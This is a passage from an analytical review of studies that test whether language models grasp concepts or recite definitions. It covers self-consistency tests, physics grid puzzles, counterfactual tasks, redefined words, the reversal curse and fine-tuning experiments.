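Mancoridis and colleagues argue that this procedure gives a lower bound on how often models misunderstand concepts. If a model rejects its own answer, either the answer or the rejection is wrong, so the model misunderstood the concept when it answered or when it graded. The procedure misses cases in which the model gives a wrong answer and then approves it, so the true rate should be at least as high as the measured one.

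Under the grading prompt, the model should approve an answer only if it is completely correct, including the reasoning. The model could therefore reject an answer because of an arithmetic slip or an ambiguous question, but the argument depends on the assumption that every mistake comes from misunderstanding the concept.

The planted errors can also distort the count of potemkins. A model told to add an error to a correct answer may change it in a way that leaves it correct. If the model then approves the altered answer, its grade is right, but the procedure still counts a potemkin. The model's failure to follow the instruction may have nothing to do with its grasp of the concept. The prompt also asks for a subtle error, so a model that is good at hiding errors makes its own grading harder.

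The 31% is therefore a lower bound on how often something went wrong, which is a much weaker claim than a lower bound on misunderstanding. The argument doesn't support the doubled figure of 0.62 even in this weaker sense. The model can also fail at two steps in each case, answering and grading. If it did each correctly 85% of the time, with independent errors, it would reject its own answers in about 25% of cases (2 × 0.85 × 0.15 ≈ 0.255).

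In the table, models that do better on one procedure tend to do worse on the other. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has nearly the worst incoherence score but the best score on the automated procedure, while Gemini 2.0 Flash does well on incoherence and worst on the automated procedure. If both procedures measured how well a model grasps concepts, models that did well on one should tend to do well on the other. The correlation is about −0.5, but nine models are too few to establish a real trade-off.

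*Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, a LessWrong forum post, raises the question of why the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 has a worse "lower bound" than DeepSeek-V3 despite being more coherent. One possibility is that reasoning models write harder questions or hide errors better. To test this, researchers could give every model the same questions and altered answers to grade, though this would no longer be purely a test of self-judgement.

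### Twelve tests on ten newer models

Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, built a larger set of self-judging tests and ran it on ten models, including GPT-4o, three versions of GPT-5 up to GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They took questions from five benchmarks covering general reasoning, medicine, finance and other professional work. Each model had to name the concept behind a question in at most three words, produce something that depended on that concept, and then judge the result. The study covers 491 concepts and 3,951 test instances.

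They measured self-consistency, meaning how often a model, asked afresh, agrees that its own output has the property it was told to give it. Since guessing succeeds more often on some tests than on others, they adjusted the scores for chance. If C is the observed rate of agreement and p is the rate expected from guessing, the adjusted score is:

adjusted score = (C − p) / (1 − p)

In one test, a model had to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the correct answer, and then answer its own question. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose "none of the above" 77% of the time. Guessing among five options would succeed 20% of the time, so Gemini's score adjusted for guessing is (0.77 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.71. An adjusted score of 0 means the model did no better than guessing, and a negative score means it did worse. For yes-or-no tests, the adjusted score equals 1 minus the incoherence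 score, so GPT-4o's incoherence of 0.64 would be an adjusted score of 0.36.

This is one of two tests that alter multiple-choice questions. In the other, the model had to rewrite the question so that the option just before the original answer became correct. Newer models did not do especially well on these tests. GPT-5.2 scored only 0.13 on the first and 0.47 on the second, even though the researchers had excluded questions it originally got wrong.

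The second family concerns explanations, and the third, which Mancoridis and Hitzig call ontological, concerns examples and properties. The table shows the results of these ten tests across all models.

| Family | What the model had to write | Agreement with itself | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations | Correct answer, correct explanation | 83% | 0.66 |
| Explanations | Correct answer, wrong explanation | 79% | 0.58 |
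| Explanations | Wrong answer, wrong explanation | 90% | 0.79 |
| Explanations | Correct answer, incomplete explanation | 46% | −0.08 |
| Examples and properties | An example | 94% | 0.89 |
| Examples and properties | A non-example | 83% | 0.67 |
| Examples and properties | An example with attributes it has | 89% | 0.78 |
| Examples and properties | An example with at least one attribute it lacks | 96% | 0.91 |
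| Examples and properties | A list of examples | 80% | 0.60 |
| Examples and properties | A list of properties | 89% | 0.77 |

Models accepted 94% of their own examples. The prompt asked them to avoid textbook cases, so memorised examples are a less likely explanation here than in the earlier study. If the models had learned only the wording of definitions, we would expect much less agreement.

Agreement was lower for lists of examples, but a list counted as agreement only if the model approved every item. If it accepted each item 98% of the time, independently, it would accept a list of ten only 82% of the time. The prompt may also have encouraged loose lists, because it gave Harvard and MIT as examples of Boston universities, though both are in Cambridge. A model that followed this loose standard when writing and a stricter one when judging would contradict itself.

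The worst result was for incomplete explanations. A model had to answer a question correctly but leave something essential out of its explanation, then judge whether that explanation was incomplete. In one case, GPT-5 diagnosed a 13-year-old girl's knee pain as osteochondritis dissecans, a disorder of the bone beneath the cartilage. It cited her age, her sports injury and where the knee was tender, and later denied that this explanation was incomplete. The test counts this as a contradiction, but GPT-5 may have given a fuller explanation than it was told to and then judged it correctly.

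Mancoridis and Hitzig checked whether failures to follow instructions could explain their results. GPT-5 Pro examined 200 outputs and flagged 37 for breaking the instructions. The researchers reviewed ten of the flagged outputs and ten of the others, and found that all 20 complied. However, GPT-5 Pro was told to check only the form of an output and ignore whether the task had succeeded. The audit therefore shows that models usually used the right format, but it gives little assurance that explanations meant to be incomplete were in fact incomplete.

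Other contradictions depended on vague wording. Gemini 2.5 Pro described the six-yard line at a football stadium as clearly marked, frequently observed and strategically important, then denied that the line had all three attributes. The model could have applied a different standard for "frequently observed" each time.

The contradictions are fairly stable. When the researchers ran 200 of the test instances five times each, on average 92% of an instance's runs gave its most common result. Most of the contradictions are therefore repeatable, whereas a single example such as GPT-4o's rhyme could be a one-off slip.

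### Why GPT-4o looks so different in the two studies

GPT-4o was the least coherent model in the 2025 study, contradicting itself 32% of the time, but one of the most consistent in the 2026 study. There it agreed with itself between 88% and 100% of the time on four of the six tests of examples and properties, and it recognised all the deliberately wrong explanations it had written for a correct answer.

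The choice of concepts probably explains part of this difference. The 2025 study gave every model the same concepts, and GPT-4o had an incoherence score of 0.88 on the game theory concepts. In the 2026 study, GPT-4o named the concepts itself, and the researchers dropped multiple-choice questions that it had answered wrongly. They therefore mostly tested it on concepts from questions it could answer.

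The wording of the questions may matter just as much. In the 2025 study, models always had to say whether a text was an instance of the concept, so the consistent answer was "no" for half the texts. In the 2026 study, a model that had written a non-example had to say whether it was an *invalid* example, so the consistent answer was "yes". The consistent answer is "yes" in all ten tests in the table above, so a model that always said "yes" would score a perfect 1 on each. Adjusting for chance does not correct this, because the adjustment assumes that a model without the concept would say "yes" only half the time.

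A bias towards "yes" could produce both of GPT-4o's results. If it accepted all its examples and 64% of its non-examples in 2025, it would have contradicted itself on 32% of all the texts, which is the rate Mancoridis and colleagues found. The same bias would have raised its scores in 2026. Researchers could check whether this happened by scoring the examples and non-examples from 2025 separately.

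Yes-bias cannot explain all the results of the newer study. Models said "no" more than half the time when asked whether their incomplete explanations were incomplete. Mistral Large agreed only 28% of the time that its own non-examples were invalid. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised every list in which it had deliberately included a false attribute, but accepted only 39% of the lists that were supposed to be entirely true. It may have been too ready to report errors, or its true lists may have contained real mistakes. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they have not fully separated self-consistency from a tendency to say yes. It would help to ask half the questions in a form where "no" is the consistent answer, as Li and colleagues did in 2023, so that a tendency to say either "yes" or "no" would not raise the score.

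### Consistent models that repeat known mistakes

Self-consistency matters in practice because developers increasingly have models review their own work. For example, when a model checks its own code for errors, the result is hard to interpret if the model applies different standards than it did when writing the code. Some researchers also train models to produce output that agrees with the models' own judgments. Mancoridis and Hitzig wanted to know whether more consistent models are also more reliable.

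They used a collection of 215 mistakes from conversations between AI doctors and patients, all of which clinicians had confirmed as mistakes. For each of 49 medical concepts, such as epilepsy and triage (deciding how urgently a patient needs care), they measured how many of the related mistakes each model repeated. They had to leave out Gemini 3 Pro because its interface was discontinued during the project. This left nine models and 440 pairs of a model and a concept, which they analysed with the following equation:

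log(Y / (1 − Y)) = β₀ + β₁A + β₂C

Here Y is the expected share of known mistakes that a model repeats, A is its accuracy on medical exam questions about the concept, and C is its self-consistency. The estimate for β₂ was 1.116, so more consistent models repeated more of the mistakes, even after the researchers controlled for exam accuracy. A self-consistency score 0.2 higher goes with about 25% higher odds of repeating a mistake (e^(0.2 × 1.116) ≈ 1.25). For a model that repeats 40% of the mistakes, the share would rise to about 45%. Mancoridis and Hitzig call this link between consistency and repeated mistakes the consistency dilemma.

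The result is plausible because a model can be consistently wrong. A person who thinks haiku follow a five-eight-five pattern would approve all her own incorrect haiku. If she noticed the extra syllable when she reread a poem, she would be less consistent but more likely to correct it. Similarly, a model that is better at judging than at writing will have a lower self-consistency score than one that makes the same mistakes in both tasks.

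Some of the medical mistakes fit this description. In one, a patient with heart disease reported chest tightness and wondered whether it was anxiety. The model replied that the symptoms were very consistent with anxiety, then listed warning signs that would call for emergency care. The clinicians thought it should have put urgent safety instructions first. A model that judges such advice adequate might give it and approve it every time.

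But shared blind spots may not explain the statistical link. The measure of repeated mistakes is based on the advice a model gives to a patient, and the model is not asked to review that advice. A bias towards "yes" could also contribute, because it would raise a model's score on ten of the twelve self-consistency tests and might make the model too ready to accept a patient's own explanation of their symptoms.

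The link also depends heavily on the test of incomplete explanations. When Mancoridis and Hitzig left that test out, the coefficient fell from 1.116 to 0.617 and was no longer statistically significant once they allowed for similarities among results from the same model (p = 0.24). It is hardest to tell in this test whether a model misjudged its explanation or failed to make it incomplete.

Most importantly, the pattern appears only in comparisons between models. When the researchers compared concepts within the same model, the coefficient fell to 0.147 and was not significantly different from zero (p = 0.66). The 440 observations therefore provide much less evidence than 440 independent observations would, because the link rests on differences among nine models that also differ in training, age and how cautiously they give advice. The within-model estimate is too imprecise to rule out a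 modest link, but it gives no reason to expect a model that is unusually consistent about epilepsy to repeat more, or fewer, of the known mistakes about it.

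## Tests that use unfamiliar formats or changed meanings

When a model defines a haiku, writes one and then approves it, all three tasks are in ordinary English, so familiar phrases could have helped each time. Researchers therefore also present concepts in forms that are rare in training text, such as gravity shown only with coloured squares. A model whose knowledge of gravity consists of sentences about it should do badly on such a test, while a model with a concept of the kind Millikan described should still identify gravity.

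Other tests keep the familiar form and change the meaning. A model might have to add numbers in base nine, or use a word in a new sense defined in the prompt. Memorised knowledge then leads to the wrong answer.

### Physics concepts drawn as coloured grids

In *The Stochastic Parrot on LLM's Shoulder* (2025), researchers from Tencent's WeChat AI, the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and Johns Hopkins University introduced PhysiCo, a test of 52 high-school physics concepts. They wanted to show that a model could describe a concept well and still fail to recognise it.

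The models did well on the verbal part. The researchers took definitions from Wikipedia, blanked out the name of the concept and obvious clues such as "Isaac Newton", and offered four possible answers. GPT-3.5 chose correctly 97.3% of the time and GPT-4 95.0%. Human graders found no factual errors in the descriptions that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 wrote themselves. GPT-4's descriptions covered 90% of the properties and examples that the researchers later drew as grids.

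The grids imitate the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. An ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of grids in which the same rule turns the first grid into the second, and the solver must apply that rule to a new grid. In PhysiCo, the solver sees three complete pairs and chooses which of four physical concepts they illustrate. Models receive the grids either as pictures or as rows of digits that stand for colours, such as 0 for black and 2 for red, with a key.

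One of the gravity questions shows an apple falling from a tree. A simplified version looks like this:

```
Input        Output
3 3 3 0      3 3 3 0
3 3 2 0      3 3 0 0
0 9 0 0      0 9 0 0
0 9 0 0      0 9 2 0
```

The 3s are leaves, the 9s are the trunk and the 2 is the apple. The solver has to notice that only the 2 has moved, straight down to the bottom edge. It must then treat the rows as heights and the bottom edge as the ground, although there is no mention of height or ground in the prompt. Knowing that gravity makes unsupported objects fall helps only after these steps. The researchers chose the wrong options by hand to avoid ambiguity, because "Move", another of the 52 concepts, would also describe this grid. Other gravity questions are harder. One shows the curved path of a thrown object, and another illustrates the inverse square law, by which gravity weakens with distance.

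The researchers drew 1,200 pairs of grids, enough for 400 questions. They made another 200 questions from existing ARC puzzles that had reminded annotators of a physical concept. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Solver | Form of the grids | Drawn grids, 27 concepts | Drawn grids, other 25 concepts | Existing ARC puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | – | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
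| GPT-3.5 | Digits | 26.5 | 24.4 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4 | Digits | 41.3 | 28.2 | 38.3 |
| GPT-4o | Digits | 34.0 | 31.3 | 35.5 |
| GPT-4o | Pictures | 52.3 | 45.2 | 36.5 |
| o1 | Pictures | 53.0 | 42.5 | 34.5 |
| o3-mini | Digits | 46.0 | 46.5 | 42.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Digits | 41.5 | 29.5 | 55.0 |
| People | Same as models | 92.0 | 89.5 | 77.8 |

The best models were 39 and 43 points behind people on the drawn grids, the gap of about 40 points that the researchers emphasise. DeepSeek-R1 was only 23 points behind on the ARC puzzles. These puzzles are also more subjective, as people objected to all four answers about 10% of the time in a sample of them.

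GPT-3.5's results are close to what we would expect from pure recitation: it scored nearly perfectly on definitions and near chance on grids. GPT-4o's results are less clear. It scored about twice as high as chance on the drawn grids when they were given as images, and it recognised the same concepts almost perfectly in real photographs. Its knowledge of these concepts therefore extends beyond the wording of definitions, though its training data may have included similar photographs.

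### Whether PhysiCo measures concepts or grid reading

The PhysiCo researchers tested whether the models understood gravity but could not read the grids. They asked GPT-4o to describe the objects in 60 pairs of grids and say what had changed. It got the shapes, colours and positions right in 86.7% of cases, far above its score on the physics questions.

This check is only partly reassuring because each question contains three pairs. If GPT-4o needed all three and misread them independently, it would read everything correctly in about 65% of questions (0.867³ ≈ 0.65). If it also knew the physics perfectly and guessed whenever it misread something, it would score about 74%. It actually scored 52% and 45% on the drawn grids. Misreading could therefore explain much of the gap between GPT-4o and people, but probably not all of it.

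The researchers also tried to make the models more familiar with grids. They gave GPT-4 solved examples about other concepts, but its score on the first set of drawn grids fell from 41.3% to 39.5% with three examples and to 32.8% with nine. They also trained two small models, Mistral and Llama 3, on thousands of grids, but both models' scores stayed near 25%. Solved examples of the *same* concepts didn't help either. With them, GPT-4's score on a set of 80 questions fell from 42.9% to 40.0%.

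The researchers conclude that the difficulty lies in the concepts themselves. GPT-4's results partly support this, though nine extra sets of digits may have made the prompt harder to follow. The training results are weaker evidence, since Mistral and Llama 3 were guessing before the training and might have needed far more of it.

The scores for individual concepts suggest the opposite. GPT-4o, which was given pictures, answered every question about vortices and buoyancy correctly but only 7% of those about inertia. GPT-4, which was given digits, got 0% on vortices, 43% on buoyancy and 80% on inertia. Each concept had at most ten questions, but it would be strange if one model understood vortices and not inertia while a closely related model had the opposite problem. The format more likely explains the difference, because a vortex is easier to recognize in a drawing than in rows of digits.

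DeepSeek-R1 had a different problem. It tended to look for an exact rule that would predict every square of the output grid. This works for ARC puzzles, which have such rules, but many of the drawn grids only suggest an event. R1 seems to have mistaken the task for one of finding exact rules, which may be why it did so much better on the ARC puzzles.

*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) gives the best evidence of how much the format matters. It uses ConceptARC, a set of 480 simple grid puzzles about 16 concepts such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". OpenAI's o3 solved 77.1% of the puzzles when the grids were given as digits, but only 5.6% when they were given as pictures. People solved 73% of them as pictures.

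Beger and colleagues also asked the models for the rule behind each answer. When the puzzles were shown as pictures and programming tools were available, o3 solved 29.2% of them but stated the intended rule for 40.0%. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 5.8% and stated the rule for 23.5%. The models often stated the right rule but produced the wrong grid, so failure in an unfamiliar format is weak evidence that a model lacks a concept.

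Correct answers can also mislead, because the solver may not have used the concept the puzzle was meant to test. In one puzzle, the solver had to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini, which was given the grids as digits, proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by the number that stood for their colour, and removing the first two. This rule fits all the examples but has nothing to do with top and bottom. About 27% of o3's correct answers in the digit format came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% of people's. The comparison isn't quite fair, because people saw colours instead of numbers and couldn't have used Gemini's shortcut.

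### Grid puzzles in late 2026

Models have improved quickly on ARC puzzles. As of December 2025, the best commercial model verified by ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the ARC competitions, had scored 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to the original puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that at least two untrained members of the public solved each puzzle in the set. In *ARC Prize 2026*, Faisal (2026) reports that the winner of this year's competition scored 91.25% on hidden puzzles, up from the previous year's winning score of 24.03%, and that four teams passed 85%.

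ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it wrote, and 99.9% when the software also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves. The rules were the same in both cases, so most of the failures in the first setup probably came from losing track of earlier work. With its reasoning preserved, and at its highest effort setting, the model needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of the levels.

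Some of these results come from whole systems rather than a language model alone. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. In this system, several copies of a model write and test candidate programs for transforming the grids, and another step revises the results. Such a system can discard many wrong attempts before it submits one answer, so its score is hard to compare with a single reply from GPT-4o.

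The PhysiCo gap is unlikely to be as large today as the roughly 40 points still given on the project page of *The Stochastic Parrot on LLM's Shoulder*. That figure describes models from 2024 and early 2025, and grids as such are no longer a serious obstacle for the best systems. But the ARC results can't show whether the gap remains, because ARC puzzles don't require the solver to connect a pattern with a physical idea. That step may still be difficult. *NICE FACT* (2026) tested models that take images as well as text on problems about motion, and found that they were poor at picking out the relevant physical laws. None scored above 40% on F1, a measure that penalises both wrong choices and missed ones.

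Weaker models also remain inconsistent on the grids. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (*ConceptARC at Scale*, 2026) created 1,600 new puzzles for the 16 ConceptARC concepts. Each puzzle has ten test grids, so that a lucky shortcut would be less likely to work on all ten. They tested only models with downloadable weights. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.48% of the test grids right. It solved at least one test grid in 93% of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23%.

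If Qwen's mistakes were spread evenly over the puzzles, it would have solved all ten grids in only about 1% of the puzzles (0.635¹⁰ ≈ 0.01). It therefore seems to have found the full rule for some puzzles and a partial rule for many others. It did well on "centre" (83%) and badly on "count" (33%) and "same and different" (36%). Mondorf and colleagues did not test people, who might also make a mistake in one of ten grids.

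They also trained a very small network, with about 18 million weights, on the grids alone. It solved all ten test grids in 58.3% of cases, more than any of the language models. It had a large advantage, since it saw 24 examples of each puzzle and the language models saw three. But the network has never processed a sentence and can't define anything, so its result still shows that a system can reliably apply a rule about grids without being able to state it, which is the reverse of recitation.

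In Qwen3.5-27B, puzzles that required the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, tended to produce similar activations even when they looked quite different. When Mondorf and colleagues compared pairs of puzzles, the pair with the same operation had the more similar activations in 73.4% of cases, where chance is 50%. For puzzles that shared a ConceptARC concept, such as "inside and outside", the figure was 64.5%. The researchers have not shown that the model uses this similarity to solve the puzzles.

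### Familiar tasks under changed rules

In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu and colleagues took familiar tasks and altered one of the assumptions behind them. *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023) writes such a task as a function:

y = f_w(x)

Here x is the question, w is the set of background assumptions and y is the correct answer. The researcher keeps the question the same and changes the assumptions. A model that has only learned which answer usually goes with the question will give the old answer.

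*Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (2023) includes the sum 75 + 48 in base nine. Base nine has no digit above 8, and the second column from the right stands for nines instead of tens. Five plus eight is thirteen, or one nine and four, so we write 4 and carry 1. Seven plus four plus one is twelve, or one nine and three. The answer is 134, whereas in base ten it would be 123.

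Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4, Claude and PaLM-2 eleven tasks, each in its usual version and in one with changed assumptions. The models did substantially worse on the altered versions, even though they understood the instructions. GPT-4's accuracy at addition fell much more slowly in base ten than in other bases as the numbers grew longer, which they took as a sign of memorisation. Yet models that did better on the usual version of a task generally also did better on the altered one, so some of their ability carried over. The researchers concluded that models can both reason and recite, in different proportions.

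A drop in accuracy isn't enough to show recitation, since people who can add quickly in base ten would also make more mistakes in base nine. The particular mistake is better evidence. A model that answers 123 has used the familiar base-ten rule, while one that answers 124 has applied the new base-nine rule but forgotten the carry.

Researchers have had a similar dispute about letter puzzles, such as what "ijk" should become if "abc" becomes "abd". As Beger and colleagues recount, a 2023 study found that GPT-3 did as well as people on them. Other researchers then altered the puzzles in ways that didn't trouble people and found that GPT-3 and GPT-4 became less accurate. The human comparison makes this stronger evidence against the models than a drop in accuracy alone would be.

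*InPhyRe Discovers* (2025) extended the idea to physics by giving models examples that contradict what they learned in training about how objects behave, and the models reasoned poorly from these examples. GPT-6 Astra's success in games with unknown rules suggests that newer models are much better at learning arbitrary rules. But a new game has no familiar answer that competes with its rules, so it doesn't test whether earlier learning interferes.

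### Words redefined in the prompt

Redefining a word directly tests whether a model only recites definitions. Suppose a prompt says that "triangle" now means a figure with four sides, then asks how many sides a triangle has. A model that only repeats what it has learned about triangles will answer three.

*When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) tested three recent models on 1,244 human-written questions of this general kind. GPT-6 Astra followed the new meaning in 99.8% of them, GPT-5.6 Terra in 95.0% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 63.0%. When Wu and Xiao removed the redefinition, the two OpenAI models used the ordinary meaning about 98% of the time, so the redefinition changed their answers. DeepSeek's low score may be partly due to this set of questions, since an earlier version did very well on other questions that supplied a definition.

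These results are evidence against the idea that the OpenAI models are bound to familiar wording. But a model that follows a new definition may still lack the concept it defines. In the triangle example, the model could copy the word "four" from the prompt. Copying would help less with a question about the sum of the angles, because the model would have to infer that the sum is now 360 degrees. Even then, it would be using its existing concept of a four-sided figure under a new name.

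A better test would define something that has no ordinary name. For example, it could define a "ladder" as a poem in which each line has one more syllable than the line before. A model with this concept should be able to pick out ladders, write one, and repair one with a missing line. It should also infer that if a ladder's first line has three syllables, its fifth has seven. If it could do all of this, it would have used one definition in the ways that an integrated concept requires. But it would still depend on having the definition in its prompt, and a model that learns a definition through training may behave differently.

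### When the definition is missing

Wu and Xiao mainly wanted to know what happens when a document gives a familiar word a special meaning and the model isn't given the definition. In one contract, "Trademarks" means only the names listed in an exhibit, and a separate clause requires a distributor to report unauthorised use of the Trademarks. Given only this clause, GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly concluded that the distributor must also report the misuse of a similar name that isn't on the list. It answered correctly when it was also given the definition.

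Wu and Xiao made a controlled version by inventing vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group. They asked multiple-choice questions without supplying the definitions. The table gives the error rates.

| Type of word | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Common word with a new meaning | 44.2% | 36.5% |
| Invented word | 25.3% | 12.7% |
| Common word with its usual meaning | 14.8% | 4.2% |

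Invented words are the rarest, but they caused fewer errors than familiar words with new meanings. The model has to work out an invented word's meaning from the passage, but it already has a meaning for a familiar word, which is wrong in this context.

The necessary information was missing, so these errors don't show that the models lack the concepts. A lawyer who saw only the reporting clause might well make the same mistake about the trademarks, though Wu and Xiao did not test people. More troublingly, the models gave little sign that anything was missing. DeepSeek V4 Flash got 229 of 761 questions wrong at first. When Wu and Xiao asked it each of those 229 questions ten more times, it repeated the same wrong answer every time on 93 of them. For common words with new meanings, its stated confidence was no better than chance at separating wrong answers from right ones.

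They also asked DeepSeek to write its own definition of each term before answering. This raised its accuracy only from 69.9% to 70.8%, because it corrected 86 answers but made 79 correct ones wrong. With the definition from the source, accuracy rose to 96.6%, so the model could apply these meanings well once it had them.

Real contracts were harder. Without the definitions, GPT-5.6 Terra made 320 errors on 1,500 questions. Supplying them corrected 163 of those errors but introduced 83 new ones. Some of the remaining errors may come from flawed questions or answers, since another model drafted both. Two other models checked 20 of the contract questions against the source, and both supported the official answer on only 13. For the invented vocabularies, both supported it on 18 of 20, so those results are more reliable.

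## Training experiments that teach a definition and test its use

A model can refer back to a definition in its prompt while answering. In a stricter test, researchers train the model on the definition and then ask questions without showing it again. The training is usually fine-tuning, a short round of further training on a small set of texts. Researchers invent the people, places or procedures in these texts, so the texts are the model's only source of information about them. If the model then does something the texts never showed, it can't simply be recalling the answer.

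The control is incomplete because the model still has skills and concepts from its original training. Thirty versions of one sentence are also a poor substitute for the varied writing from which it learned about haiku. Many of these experiments teach single facts, which are not concepts in the sense used here. But a definition is a fact about what a word means, so how models use new facts gives some indication of how they would use new definitions.

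### The reversal curse

Someone who learns that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies* can also say who composed it, but *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that language models often can't. The researchers invented 90 facts about celebrities, wrote each in 30 different wordings, and fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on them. The name always came before the description in 30 of the facts and always after it in another 30. The last 30 appeared in both orders, to teach the model that such statements can be reversed.

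| Order in training | Correct when the question keeps that order | Correct when the question reverses it |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% is lower partly because a description is harder to reproduce word for word than a name. When the model was trained on names followed by descriptions and then given a description, it assigned the correct name no higher a probability than a random one. This result held for larger models, other training settings and a different model family, Llama.

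Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 about real celebrities. It named a celebrity's parent correctly 79% of the time, but named the celebrity only 33% of the time when given the parent. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but couldn't name him as her son. This is weaker evidence because the researchers didn't know what was in GPT-4's training data, and OpenAI may have trained it to avoid answering questions about private individuals.

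The training task explains much of the reversal curse. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that a sentence of the form "A is B" trains the model to predict B after A, which raises P(B | A). The reversed question depends on P(A | B), which the sentence doesn't directly train. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves a version of this for a simplified model in which one block of weights stores the links from A to B and another stores the links from B to A. Training only on forward statements leaves the second block at zero, so the model has no basis for preferring the right answer to the reversed question.

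Berglund and colleagues found that models can infer "B is A" without difficulty when "A is B" is in the prompt. The reversal curse therefore doesn't show that models lack the concept of identity, or of being someone's mother. They have the relevant concept but can't apply it to a fact they learned in training, because the question doesn't cause them to retrieve that fact.

This matters for definitions because defining a haiku goes from the name to a description, while recognising one goes from a description, or a poem, to the name. A model that had only read sentences beginning "A haiku is" might recite the definition and still fail to produce the word "haiku" when asked what such poems are called. Training text contains plenty of sentences in both orders about haiku, but perhaps not about a rare term such as "accismus".

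### Remedies, and whether they produce one concept

Several changes to training reduce the reversal curse. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on each text forwards and backwards, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama with GLM, a model trained with a different objective. On one set of reversed questions, GLM answered about 80% correctly and Llama answered none. A new fine-tuning method raised Llama's score by about 70 percentage points.

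Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, asked whether such remedies give a model one piece of knowledge that works in both directions. They tested two forms of training that hide words and make the model restore them. Masked training gives the model the text on both sides of a gap. The other form adapts this for ordinary left-to-right models by placing a gapped copy of the sentence before the complete one. The table shows accuracy on facts given to the models in only one direction.

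| Facts | Masked training | Left-to-right training with a gapped copy | Either method, if the model never has to predict the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented symbols | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons of nonsense creatures | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Fictional celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The last column shows that the remedies work only if training includes the prediction that the reversed question requires. The first two columns don't isolate the effect of the method, because the researchers used different models for the creatures and celebrities, BERT and Gemma.

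Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the models' activations just before they answered. The activations for a fact and its reversal were far apart, and a simple classifier found no consistent shift from one to the other that distinguished reversals from other pairs of facts. The researchers concluded that the models had probably stored two separate entries. The evidence fits that conclusion, but the model is about to write a different name in each case, and this alone could push the activations apart even if both answers drew on the same stored fact. The classifier could also have missed a more complicated relationship.

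Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, suggest that the curse arises because models represent the same concept inconsistently and entangle it with others. Their alternative design overcame the curse without reversed or gapped training text, which suggests that the two-entry solution isn't the only one.

### Rules that the training text never states

Models look much more flexible in other experiments. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances between known cities and places with names such as "City 50337". No training document gave the location of City 50337, and every known city in the training data was at least 2,000 kilometres from it. They added small errors to the distances so that the model couldn't match them to figures it had memorised.

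"City 50337" stood for Paris. Across five places labelled this way, the fine-tuned models named the right city 56% of the time, with no distances in the prompt and no written reasoning. The training text never mentioned food. When asked to choose a food commonly eaten in each place, the models still gave the correct option an average probability of 57%, with wrong options drawn from neighbouring countries.

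Treutlein and colleagues did the same with 19 simple functions. One training example might show only that a function with a meaningless name turns 19 into 6. After many such examples, the model could often write the rule, here "divide by 3 and round down". It could also work backwards from an output to an input. It learned some rules it was unlikely to have seen often, such as adding 883, but showed no sign of being able to write the definition of the simpler rule "add 5". It was also weak at combining functions, beating the baseline by 6% when it had to apply one function after another.

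A third task used biased coins, with the result of one flip in each training document. It takes at least 122 flips to distinguish a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time with 90% confidence. When asked directly, all the models preferred 80%, which was wrong for those trained on the 70% coin. But the models trained on the 80% coin preferred that answer more strongly, and the researchers could use this to identify which coin 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models had seen. The models had evidently learned the difference between the coins.

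These results are strong evidence against pure recitation, since there was no definition to recite, but they don't show that the models built a new concept. GPT-3.5 already knew about Paris, its country and its food. Once it had linked "City 50337" to Paris, it could use all of that knowledge. It also already knew how to add, subtract and undo both operations. Treutlein and colleagues give this as a reason why the reversal curse didn't affect the functions. Models had no such existing knowledge about Daphne Barrington, one of the invented celebrities.

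### The same text in training and in the prompt

*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compares fine-tuning Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of texts with placing those texts in its prompt. The researchers asked the model the same questions in both cases.

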